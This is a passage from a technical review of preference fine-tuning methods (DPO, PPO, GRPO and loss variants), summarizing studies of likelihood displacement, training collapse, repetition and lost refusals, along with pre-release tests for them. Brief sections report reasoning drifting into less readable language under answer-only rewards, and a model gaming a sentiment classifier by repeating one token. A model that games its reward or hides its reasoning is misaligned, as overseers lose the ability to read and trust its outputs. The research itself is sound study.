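Xu and colleagues then varied the match between model and data in a larger experiment. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and treated the more helpful response as the preferred one if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They first trained Llama 2 7B by SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. In some runs they added SFT on safe responses from SafeRLHF to bring the model closer to the preference data.

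| Training | Helpfulness score | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|
| General SFT only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO after general SFT | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| DPO after added SFT on safe responses | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| DPO, filtering out pairs of two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| DPO, filtering out pairs of two safe responses | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9% |
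| PPO after general SFT | 1.69 | 99.5% |
| PPO after added SFT on safe responses | 4.47 | 99.6% |

The added SFT raised the safety rate of DPO by 16.4 points without changing the loss, which suggests that the mismatch had lowered the rate. In iterative DPO, the model with the added SFT generated new responses, a reward model labeled them, and each round used the latest model as the reference. The first round reached a safety rate of 86.7%, compared with 71.8% when DPO trained the same starting model on the fixed pairs.

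That comparison changes the labels as well as the responses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of fresh responses. Filtering also raised the safety rate to 95.8% without any new responses, but it made the model less helpful. Fresh data didn't close the gap with PPO, since even after four rounds the iterative DPO model was less helpful than the model with general SFT only.

The study's clearest case of broken output comes from programming. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on correct and incorrect programs from CodeContest, a set of competition problems. After one pass of DPO, the model wrote many meaningless code snippets. They measured the share of problems it solved when it could write 1,000 programs and submit ten of them:

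| Training | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.2% |
| DPO on the dataset's programs | 0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% |
| PPO | 22.4% |

Iterative DPO avoided a total collapse but still did much worse than SFT. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain this, because running a program against tests is a nearly perfect way to label it.

On APPS, another programming benchmark, iterative DPO also did worse than SFT, solving 34.2% of the introductory problems instead of 38.6%. However, its data were only partly fresh, because the preferred program came from the dataset whenever none of the model's five attempts at a problem was correct. PPO solved 44.4%, but only after Xu and colleagues had normalized its rewards, used large batches and let the reference model change gradually. Without these measures it solved 18.0%, less than iterative DPO.

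### When fresh samples matter most

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether a method samples new responses during training from whether it penalizes any responses. Comparisons of PPO and DPO often mix up these two properties. PPO does both, while DPO penalizes responses but doesn't sample new ones. SFT on the best of several fresh samples uses new responses but penalizes none.

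The first experiment used a toy problem with ten-token responses. Training on older samples slowed learning considerably when the reference model rarely wrote the best responses, but did much less harm when those responses were already common.

They found the same pattern in language models whose reward depended only on length. When the reward favored the shortest responses, PPO did better with frequent fresh samples. When it favored the average length in the dataset, sampling more often made little difference. Fresh samples helped most when they truncated most of the responses in the preference data, so that the data differed from the model's own output. Fresh samples also gave higher rewards in a more realistic test with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

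These gains required no new human judgements, because a reward model trained on the original pairs scored the fresh responses. Samples could also be reused, since PPO did about as well with eight updates per sample as with one.

Among methods that used only fixed data, those with penalties also learned faster than those that only imitated good responses. Removing penalties to prevent degenerate output could therefore slow learning. But Tajwar and colleagues measured reward, and a model's average reward can rise even as a few of its responses become degenerate.

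*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* tested DPO with freshly sampled preferred responses, starting from an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and the UltraFeedback dataset. It replaced the dataset's preferred responses with the model's own samples that a reward model scored highest, then repeated the process with the newly trained model.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first model |
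|---|---|
| One replacement against original data | 52.7% |
| Two replacements against one | 52.1% |
| Two replacements against original data | 58.6% |

The gains from each round are small, and they may come from the higher quality of the preferred responses rather than their freshness, because choosing the best sample changes both.

The paper also proves that online DPO converges to the right answer in a simple model whose response is a single number with random noise. If $\sigma_0^2$ is the initial variance of that noise, the average error after $t$ rounds is

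$$\frac{\beta}{\beta+2t\sigma_0^2}$$

times the initial error. With $\beta=2$ and $\sigma_0^2=1$, half the error remains after one round and a tenth after nine. The variance shrinks by the same factor, so the model loses variety as it becomes more accurate. The proof assumes that the samples cover every possible response, which no real dataset can do.

### On-policy pairs are not a cure

In the refusal experiment in *Unintentional Unalignment*, DPO made the models refuse less often even though they had written both responses in every pair. This is strong evidence that training on fixed responses from other sources is not the only cause of the problem. Sampling both responses from one model can even make the problem worse, because its answers to the same prompt are often similar.

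Those responses were on-policy only when training began, so continually sampling new ones might have limited the damage. But even with continual sampling, the larger Apertus 1.5 model wrote short, brittle answers after online DPO.

### Correct answers that lose probability in GRPO

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming often uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. GRPO then subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. If a fraction $p$ of the answers is correct, the resulting weights, called advantages, are

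$$A^+=\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad A^-=-\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

With six correct answers out of eight, each correct answer has a weight of 0.58 and each incorrect one −1.73. Training raises the log-probabilities of the correct answers and lowers those of the incorrect ones in proportion to these weights.

Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that GRPO amounts to a preference comparison between two groups of responses. The weights on the responses add up to zero, so a single step depends on differences between log-probabilities, much as a DPO step does. They therefore looked for likelihood displacement in three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. For each question, they made one GRPO update, measured the change in the correct answers' log-probability, and reset the model.

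On some questions the correct answers barely gained probability, and on others they lost it, most noticeably in a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The researchers call this lazy likelihood displacement. When they removed the penalty on incorrect answers, the correct answers usually gained much more probability, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the displacement.

The incorrect answers to the affected questions were often nearly correct. For example, when asked how many prime numbers below 30 are odd, the model gave an answer that used the right method but left out 29, and GRPO penalized the sound steps along with the mistake. Deng and colleagues explain the effect with a formula that extends the one behind the CHES score. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) analyzes SFT, DPO and GRPO in a single framework.

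Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B averaged 41.1% on five benchmarks with the full penalty and 39.8% without it. Exempting only the tokens that did most harm to correct answers raised the average to 41.9%. Most of that 0.8-point gain over the full penalty comes from one additional problem solved on a 30-problem test, so it is weak evidence that the exemption helps.

### Collapse in search agents

The consequences can be much worse when a model uses tools. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters to answer questions using a search engine. Training with ordinary GRPO collapsed within 300 steps in all four versions they tried.

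In the most closely examined run, the probability of correct responses stayed flat at first while the reward rose, then fell slowly between steps 60 and 120 as the reward kept rising. After about step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the reward collapsed. The model began to write random, nonsensical tokens before the final collapse, so the early signs of failure were not visible in the rising reward.

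One cause seems to be that GRPO gives every action in a response the same weight. By step 140, about 60% of the incorrect responses began with a search that found the same documents as a correct response. GRPO penalized these good searches because the final answer was wrong. Search results also put unfamiliar text into the context, which makes the model's next words less probable.

The squeezing effect concentrates probability on the most likely tokens. In the search agents, however, entropy rose sharply before the collapse, so probability spread over more tokens. Response length stayed nearly constant, so loops and missed endings don't appear to explain the collapse.

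Deng and colleagues tested their explanation by adding a penalty for lowering the probability of responses that were at least as good as their group's average. A very weak penalty delayed the collapse from about step 200 to step 220, and a stronger one prevented it. This is evidence that the falling probability contributes to the collapse. However, the penalty also restrains training more generally, so comparing it with another restraint of similar strength would make the case stronger. PPO has been comparatively stable in this kind of training, so the failure isn't common to all reinforcement learning.

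### Language drift under checkable rewards

When a reward depends only on the final answer, the reasoning before it can take any form that leads to that answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study the result, which they call language drift. They define it as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\mathrm{human}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

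They prove that this drift has no upper limit when training requires only that the expected reward never falls. The drift is limited in SFT because the loss trains the model to match a fixed distribution of text. Like the result about DPO's minimizers, the theorem shows that an objective allows an outcome, but not that training will produce it. It also doesn't cover training with a KL penalty.

By a further theorem, any limit on drift also limits the achievable reward. This doesn't establish Sullivan and Koller's conclusion that developers can't keep reasoning readable without losing performance. If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, a model's drift grows without limit as its accuracy approaches 100%, because its probability of giving the wrong answers that people sometimes give approaches zero. This happens even if all its reasoning is in perfect English. Sullivan and Koller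 acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as a change in language.

The experiments compare SFT with a variant of GRPO on GSM8K, with five runs per method for each of three small base models. They measure how readable the reasoning is by showing part of it to three other models, without the question, and having them guess the final answer.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
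|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training, first or last answer | 8% | 3% | 61% |
| Accuracy after reinforcement learning | 23% | 12% | 79% |
| Accuracy after SFT | 32% | 24% | 63% |
| Readability, reinforcement learning minus SFT | −0.24 | −0.17 | +0.02 |
| The same difference at similar accuracy | −0.28 | −0.18 | +0.01 |

Reinforcement learning produced less readable reasoning than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in Llama and Gemma, but not in Qwen. One Llama model, for instance, mixed up the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Separate runs of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after SFT, so each run seems to have changed the reasoning in a different way.

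Sullivan and Koller attribute drift to novel tasks, where the model has to discover new behavior. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two-thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its answer instead of writing another question. The results fit this explanation, but they come from three models and one dataset. The SFT models also learned from worked solutions, so part of the gap may exist because SFT made reasoning clearer, not because reinforcement learning made it worse.

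### Specific and shared failures

With a relative-likelihood objective, a model can reach a perfect loss while putting nearly all its probability on responses that nobody has judged. This is the failure most specific to these objectives, and it requires fixed pairs as well as a relative loss. A single GRPO step is also relative, but GRPO samples the next batch from the updated model. If half of the new answers are nonsense, the reward falls, provided that the reward function can detect the problem.

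Good responses can lose probability whether training uses fixed preference pairs or freshly sampled responses. This can happen whenever training penalizes similar responses that depend on the same parameters. The two kinds of training also share some visible failures. Sullivan and Koller cite a 2022 study in which reinforcement learning against a sentiment classifier taught models to repeat one token. They also cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese after training with checkable rewards. A reward for keeping to one language made the model's output more readable but lowered its performance.

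It is harder to tell whether faulty endings come from using fixed pairs. DPO's loss creates the pairwise conflict over the end-of-turn token, but GRPO could create a similar conflict because it also penalizes that token at the end of every incorrect answer. Reinforcement learning improved stopping in Qwen because the reward counted only the last answer in the text, so the model could lose its reward by continuing with another question.

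## Changes to the loss that hold the preferred response up

In an earlier example, the reference model gave the preferred response a probability of 0.4, the rejected one 0.2 and all other responses 0.4. Model A gives them 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01, and model B gives them 0.2, 0.02 and 0.78, but the DPO loss is 0.616 for both. Filtering the data by CHES score, averaging over tokens and masking formatting tokens do not remove this ambiguity. Other methods change the loss so that the preferred response's own probability matters.

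The comparison uses $G^+$ and $G^-$, the gains in log-probability of the preferred and rejected responses since training began. The DPO loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta(G^+-G^-))$. It starts at 0.693, so a model with a higher loss counts as worse than the reference. The calculations below use $\beta=0.1$ unless stated otherwise. A third model, Model C, gives the preferred response a probability of 0.2, the rejected one $10^{-18}$ and everything else the remaining 0.8, and its DPO loss is only 0.02.

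### Rewarding the preferred response directly

The simplest repair adds the SFT loss on the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues (2024) used a loss of this kind in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* and found the added term crucial for training on reasoning problems. Meta used a coefficient of $\alpha=0.2$ for Llama 3. With that value, the loss is 0.637 for model A and 0.938 for model B, so model B, which has 0.78 of its probability outside the pair, is now clearly worse. Model C's loss rises from 0.02 to 0.34, and making the rejected response less likely can't remove that increase.

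The term also makes it harder for an update to lower the preferred response's probability. Under DPO, that happens when the inner product of the two gradients exceeds $\|g^+\|^2$. With the added term, the condition becomes

$$\langle g^+,g^-\rangle>\Big(1+\frac{\alpha}{c}\Big)\|g^+\|^2,\qquad c=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)$$

At the start of training, $c$ is 0.05, so $\alpha=0.2$ makes the threshold five times as high. The threshold keeps rising because $c$ shrinks as the margin grows, while $\alpha$ stays constant.

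This assumes that $\alpha$ multiplies a sum over tokens. Some developers use the average instead. For a 200-token response, a coefficient of 0.2 on the average is the same as 0.001 on the sum, so the threshold starts only 2% higher than under DPO. If the coefficient is too large, training becomes mostly imitation and can take the model far from the reference. *Rethinking DPO* calculates that with $\alpha=1$ on the sum, the added term pushes the preferred response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does.

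*Smaug* (Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues, 2024) concentrates on pairs that differ by only a few tokens, such as two solutions to a mathematics problem with one number changed. Before that number, both responses have the same context, so the upward and downward pushes on each token cancel. At the number, the preferred token becomes more likely. After it, the same words follow slightly different contexts, and the model often predicts them more confidently after the correct number. The push on a token is proportional to one minus its probability, so the downward push on these words in the rejected response can outweigh the upward push in the preferred one, as it can for end-of-turn tokens.

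These small losses add up. If the correct number goes from a probability of 0.5 to certainty, the response gains 0.69 in log-probability. If 30 later tokens each fall from 0.90 to 0.87, it loses 1.02. (Razin and colleagues later found that edit distance did not predict which pairs caused a fall, so this can't be the whole explanation.)

Their remedy, DPO-Positive or DPOP, adds a penalty that applies only when the preferred response drops below its reference probability:

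$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[G^+-G^--\lambda\max(0,-G^+)\big]\Big)$$

With $\lambda=5$, model A's loss stays at 0.616 and model B's rises to 0.790. But model C's loss is only 0.028, because the penalty is inside the sigmoid, where a wide enough margin can offset it. *Rethinking DPO* objects more generally that DPOP still has optimal solutions in which the preferred response is unlikely. The penalty can still change the course of training, because while it applies, it multiplies the upward push on the preferred response by $1+\lambda$, or six here.

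### Weakening the push against the rejected response

Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected response's gain by a number $f$ slightly below one. Their loss, DPO-Shift, is

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta[G^+-f\,G^-]\big)$$

At $f=0.95$ the losses for models A and B are nearly equal, at 0.618 and 0.621. The effect is larger for long responses, because their log-probabilities can fall much further. If both responses lose another 100 in log-probability, the margin in DPO doesn't change, but with $f=0.95$ the corresponding quantity falls by 5.

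With $f=1.05$ it would grow by 5, so training could reduce the loss indefinitely by making both responses less likely. Yang and colleagues tried this value on Llama 3 8B, and the small change in the penalty soon led the model to produce unreadable text. They don't describe the text in detail or count failures.

Bounded DPO, the method proposed in *Rethinking DPO*, limits how much the rejected response can contribute. It replaces that response's probability with a mixture of its current and reference probabilities:

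$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[G^+-\log(\mu e^{G^-}+1-\mu)\big]\Big)$$

With $\mu=0.5$, the logarithm can't fall below −0.69, so any further widening of the margin has to come from the preferred response. Model A's loss is 0.638. Model B's is 0.698, slightly worse than before training. Model C's is 0.693, so making the rejected response practically impossible hasn't reduced its loss.

The formula guarantees that $G^+$ is at least $\log(1-\mu)$ if the loss on a pair is no higher than at the start. When $\mu=0.5$, the preferred response therefore keeps at least half its reference probability. This is a strict limit for a long response, which DPO can make many orders of magnitude less likely. But the guarantee covers a single pair, and ordinary training lowers the average loss over thousands of pairs, so the loss on some of them can rise.

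Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, weaken the penalty only for rejected responses that are already unlikely. They multiply $G^-$ by a gate

$$w=\sigma\big(50\,(s-0.1)\big)$$

where $s$ is the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities. The gate is close to one when $s$ is well above 0.1 and falls below 1% as $s$ approaches zero. It resembles the weight on easy negatives in the image-caption study described earlier.

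If each response in the example is a single token, the gate is 0.38 for model A and 0.018 for model B. Nearly all of model B's remaining gradient then goes toward raising the preferred response. The loss is 0.639 for model A and 0.726 for model B, but the gradient matters more than these loss values because training treats the gate as a constant when computing it.

### Replacing the KL divergence

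*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* changes the objective from which DPO starts. In place of the KL divergence it uses

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $f(t)$ is the penalty for changing a response's probability by a factor of $t$. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the KL divergence. This function is lowest at $t=1/e$, or about 0.37.

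The same DPO loss also follows from a flawed objective that applies the divergence only to responses in the data. The paper proves that an optimum of that objective gives each of those responses at most 37% of its reference probability, provided that some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. To remove this incentive, $f$ has to be lowest at one or above. The proposed method, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at exactly one. Its loss is

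$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[G^+e^{-G^+}-G^-e^{-G^-}\big]\Big)$$

In the example, this loss is lower for the wrong model, at 0.109 for model B and 0.592 for model A, because the exponential factors magnify falls in probability. Model B's rejected response has fallen to a tenth of its reference probability, so its change is weighted by 10, while its preferred response has fallen by half, so that change is weighted by only 2. This is consistent with the theory, which shows that the condition on $f$ is necessary for avoiding displacement but not that it is sufficient.

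The paper attributes the method's success to a stronger push back toward the reference when the preferred response's log-probability falls. That push does get stronger, but so does the downward push on a rejected response as its log-probability falls. The method probably also works because training on each pair ends sooner. At $\beta=0.01$, the value in the paper's experiments, the loss on a pair is already below 0.02 when the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 4.5. DPO needs a margin of about 400 to reach the same loss.

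### Effects on probability

These losses usually keep the preferred response more probable than DPO does. *Rethinking DPO* compared three of them with DPO on a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, trained for 100 passes over 1% of UltraFeedback. DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and rejected responses. DPOP, bounded DPO and DPO with the added likelihood term all made the preferred response more probable and the rejected one less probable. The likelihood term pushed the preferred response's probability toward 1 and moved the model far from its reference, while the other two losses kept the model close to it. Developers normally train for far fewer than 100 passes, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its usual size.

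Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for one pass over the data, then measured its perplexity on held-out preferred responses from UltraFeedback. Perplexity was 19.0 under DPO and 4.5 under DPO-Shift with $f=0.95$, which means the typical token had a probability of about 5% after DPO and 22% after DPO-Shift.

Mouiche and Bahi found much less benefit from DPO-Shift. They trained the 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogues and also tracked unrelated responses:

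| Training | Change in margin | Change for preferred responses | Change for unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | +14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gated DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

IPO trains toward a fixed margin instead of an ever wider one, and Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards toward a fixed target. Cal-DPO reversed the fall in the log-probability of preferred responses almost as well as gating did. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting the margin. Gating did more to preserve the log-probability of the unrelated responses.

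Gated DPO made preferred responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But gating isn't always necessary. With the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, ordinary DPO lowered the average log-probability of preferred responses by only 0.06 on one dataset and raised it by 1.13 on the other.

SquaredPO slowed the fall in the probability of preferred responses but did not eliminate it. The main experiment trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR for four passes. Among the preferred responses that lost probability in the first pass, 99.99% lost more in the second under DPO, compared with 10.91% under SquaredPO. For a small Qwen2 model on UltraFeedback, the figures were 93.72% under DPO and 25.56% under SquaredPO. The average drop in probability was also much smaller under SquaredPO.

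### Effects on answer quality

Better answers don't reliably follow. *Rethinking DPO* tested its models on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 instructions whose fulfillment software can check, and on GSM8K:

| Training | IFEval, 0.5 billion parameters | IFEval, 7 billion parameters | GSM8K, 0.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
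| DPOP | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Bounded DPO scored highest on every test, but the experimenters ran each setting only once, and gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The likelihood term raised the probability of preferred responses the most in the earlier experiment, but it scored lowest on GSM8K in this one.

DPO-Shift shows more clearly that probability and quality can change separately. At $f=0.95$, where perplexity improved so much, Llama 3 8B scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, slightly below its 6.51 after DPO. Its best score was 6.74, at $f=0.9$. Yang and colleagues tried 16 settings on each of two models. Seven beat DPO with Llama and three did with Qwen2 7B, so a developer who picked a setting without testing it would probably not have improved on DPO.

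In a second test, a judge model compared the answers directly, and DPO-Shift won consistently when $f$ was close to one. But the judge's prompt included the preferred response from the dataset and instructions to consider how close each answer was to it, which favors a method designed to keep such responses probable.

SquaredPO's main advantage appears when training goes on too long. The table gives win rates against the model before preference training, on TL;DR prompts with GPT-4 as the judge:

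| Passes through the data | DPO | SquaredPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

After four passes, SquaredPO was far ahead of DPO but barely better than no preference training. After one pass, the two methods were also nearly equal on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, so a developer who stopped there would have had no reason to choose SquaredPO. The experiment used standard DPO settings without tuning them for SquaredPO, which may have worsened its results.

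The evidence on the quality of gated models' responses comes from 30 prompts. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared gated models with their ungated counterparts, and the gated models won more than half the time in all 32 comparisons, with win rates from 52.0% to 68.7%. This consistency is encouraging, but the comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same prompts and many of the same models.

### Twenty variants on one task

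Most of these results come from the people who proposed the methods. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared DPO with 19 other losses in a single software framework. Li trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 Instruct model on pairs of its own answers to GSM8K problems, ran every variant five times, and measured accuracy on the test problems.

With 19 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false positive is 62% even if all the variants are equally good. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests and requires a $p$-value below 0.0026. No variant was significantly better than DPO by that standard:

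| Variant | Difference from DPO in percentage points | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO | +4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| Cal-DPO | +2.40 | 0.093 |
| SimPO | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

This is a useful check on claims of improvement, but weak evidence that the variants are all equivalent. Li says the design had 80% power to detect a difference of one point, yet differences of about four points were not statistically significant. For twelve variants, all five runs ended with exactly the same loss because a software fault kept the order of the data from changing, so those runs were not independent repeats.

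The two highest-ranked variants both support the preferred response directly, since ORPO combines a preference term with SFT. Their lead might come from imitation alone, because in separate runs at this size, SFT on correct answers reached 54.4% and DPO 49.1%. At 7 billion parameters, SFT scored 76.4%, below DPO at 83.9% and SimPO, the worst method at the smaller size, at 85.8%. Li did not repeat the 20-way comparison at that size.

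The study used each variant's published default settings and did not include DPO-Shift, bounded DPO, gated DPO or SquaredPO. It gives developers a reason to ask for independent tests of those methods, but doesn't show that they fail.

### Losing abilities while the preferred response holds steady

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* shows that a model can get much worse even when the preferred responses keep their probability. The loss was length-normalized DPO plus a likelihood term with a coefficient of 0.5. The preference data were mostly long analytical answers about company filings, with some calls to software tools. Eight training runs started from the same SFT checkpoint, and each was tested on three 160-question tasks.

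| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in the correct answer's log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extract three facts from a filing | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.15 |
| Write a tool call | 98.75% | 95.23% | −1.04 |
| Assign a query to one of five categories | 93.75% | 63.59% | −1.47 |

The preferred responses in the training data stayed close to their original probability throughout. More than 96% of the margin came from suppressing the rejected responses, whose tokens became about 1.2 million times less likely on average. Correct answers to the category task also lost probability, although they did not appear in the preference data. The likelihood term acts directly only on text in the data, and it protects other good answers only to the extent that they depend on the same parameters.

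Partway through training, 19.6% of answers to the category task did not begin with a valid label, and at the end 10.6% still didn't. The model typically made up a label in the right style, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Meanwhile, the share of answers with a valid but wrong label rose to 25.8%.

The study had no run without the likelihood term, so it can't show whether the term limited the damage, contributed to it or made no difference. It also can't separate the effect of penalizing rejected responses from that of rewarding long preferred ones. It does show that training can go wrong even when the likelihood of the preferred response stays steady.

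### Repetition, language and endings as outcomes

None of the comparisons above measured repetition, switching into the wrong language or missed endings. The closest measurement is the rate of invalid labels. Yang and colleagues remark that DPO's answers were generally longer and less meaningful than those of DPO-Shift, but they give no lengths or failure rates.

In an experiment described earlier, Lai and colleagues found the least repetition when they reduced the weight of shared tokens only in the rejected reply. This supports weakening the penalty on the rejected reply, at least for short replies that share much of their text. The loss for the byte-level model, also described earlier, directly rewarded the preferred response, but the model's output still grew much longer.

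## Tests that could catch these failures before release

Studies of new loss functions rarely counted loops, unintended language switches or responses that failed to stop, so developers who adopt one of these functions still have to test for such failures. Some warning signs can appear during training, but most of the failures are visible only in the model's output.

### Probability and quality

An obvious quantity to watch during training is the probability of the preferred responses. Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether it predicts the quality of a model's answers. They trained a proprietary model with 7 billion parameters and Cohere's Command R, with 35 billion, on UltraFeedback and on a private preference dataset. They compared DPO, IPO and a hinge loss, with six settings for each. The hinge loss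 on a pair is

$$\max\big(0,\;1-[\ell(y^+)-\ell(y^-)]\big)$$

where $\ell$ is a response's average log-probability per token. A pair stops contributing once the preferred response leads by 1. The researchers added a term that discourages the preferred response from falling below its reference probability.

Each model answered 433 prompts. A reward model scored the answers against those of GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models, and the difference in scores gave a win probability, which was used to measure quality.

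Win probability did not reliably rise with the probability of preferred responses or with the gap in probability between preferred and rejected responses. It was often highest when these measures were in the middle of their ranges. A curve fitted the results better than a straight line, with about 25% less error for both models. Under DPO and IPO, very wide gaps coincided with falling win probabilities after about 1,000 steps. The probability of preferred responses had no significant correlation with answer length.

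This may be partly because models that kept the preferred responses more probable did better on factual questions, while models whose preferred responses became somewhat less probable wrote more varied text. A developer therefore can't set a minimum log-probability and treat every model above it as safe.

### Two warning signs in the top ten tokens

Shi and colleagues suggest watching the ten most likely next tokens instead. If their probabilities are $p_1,\dots,p_{10}$, the two quantities to compute are

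$$M=\sum_{i=1}^{10}p_i,\qquad H=-\sum_{i=1}^{10}q_i\log_2 q_i,\qquad q_i=\frac{p_i}{M}$$

$M$ is the total probability of the ten tokens. $H$ is their entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability and 3.32 bits when all ten are equally likely. A developer would average both over many token positions and repeat the measurement at each checkpoint.

The formula in the study leaves open whether to divide by $M$ first. *LP-SFT* (2026), a method for supervised fine-tuning, does this explicitly for the top 30 tokens. Without the division, the entropy also changes when probability leaves the top ten. These invented cases show how the two quantities behave:

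| Case | Top token | Each of the next nine | Total $M$ | Entropy $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 2.14 |
| Probability concentrates on the top token | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Probability leaves the top ten | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 2.14 |
| The whole distribution flattens | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 2.87 |

Under DPO and IPO, entropy first rose and then fell, and it often began to fall when win probability peaked. Shi and colleagues think the preferred tokens first lose probability to reasonable alternatives and then become less likely than other tokens in the top ten. Under the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the total probability of the top ten tokens fell as the answers got worse.

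A developer who tracked only entropy would have missed the decline under the hinge loss. One who tracked only the total would miss concentration, because the total rises in that case. Neither quantity changes if a good token and a bad one swap probabilities. For example, if the end-of-turn token drops from 0.60 to 0.04 while the first word of an unnecessary offer of help rises from 0.04 to 0.60, the set of ten probabilities is the same, but the model now usually fails to stop.

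Rare failures are also hard to detect from averages. If one response in 2,000 turns into a loop with almost no entropy, the average entropy across responses falls from 2.14 to about 2.139.

Shi and colleagues propose stopping training when entropy drops below a threshold, but they don't specify the threshold or test the rule. They measured win probability rather than broken text. They suggest that a falling total could lead to language switching, but they didn't count switches. A reversal in either signal is a good reason to sample from that checkpoint, but not enough to reject it.

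### Later evidence on entropy

High entropy doesn't guarantee stable training. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports that adding a reward for entropy can fail to stabilize training as expected. In the search agents that collapsed under GRPO, entropy rose sharply before the collapse, so an alarm set only for falling entropy would not have gone off.

Entropy can also serve as an alarm within a single response, since a model usually becomes very confident once it starts looping. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) tested this alarm on three instruction-tuned models and compared it with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They set each alarm to go off on about 5% of healthy responses in a validation set.

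| Model | Loops detected from entropy | Median first alarm from entropy | Median first alarm from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 100% | 536 tokens after the loop began | 172 tokens before |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 964 tokens after | 137 tokens before |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 496 tokens after | 108 tokens after |

Entropy was good at detecting loops but poor at predicting them. Detection is enough for a test before release, because the developer can examine the finished response. Prediction matters more for software that has to interrupt a loop while a user is waiting.

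### Comparing outputs before and after preference training

The most direct test is to give the same prompts to the model before and after preference training and count the failures in both sets of responses. The tests below are a proposal, although researchers have tried several of them separately.

| Failure | What to count | Published basis for a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Repeated sequences of tokens or list entries | Several rules for deciding whether a response is a loop |
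| Runaway output | Responses that reach the length cap | Good evidence that the cap can identify loops, but no accepted maximum rate |
| Faulty ending | Responses without an end-of-turn token, and those that stop mid-sentence | No established threshold |
| Self-dialogue | Role headers in the raw tokens, and labels such as "User:" in the text | No established threshold |
| Language switching | Line-level and word-level pass rates | A benchmark defines errors, but not an acceptable error rate |
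| Excess length | Median and 99th-percentile length for each type of prompt | No established threshold |
| Lost refusals | Refusals of unsafe prompts, and of harmless prompts that resemble them | No established threshold |

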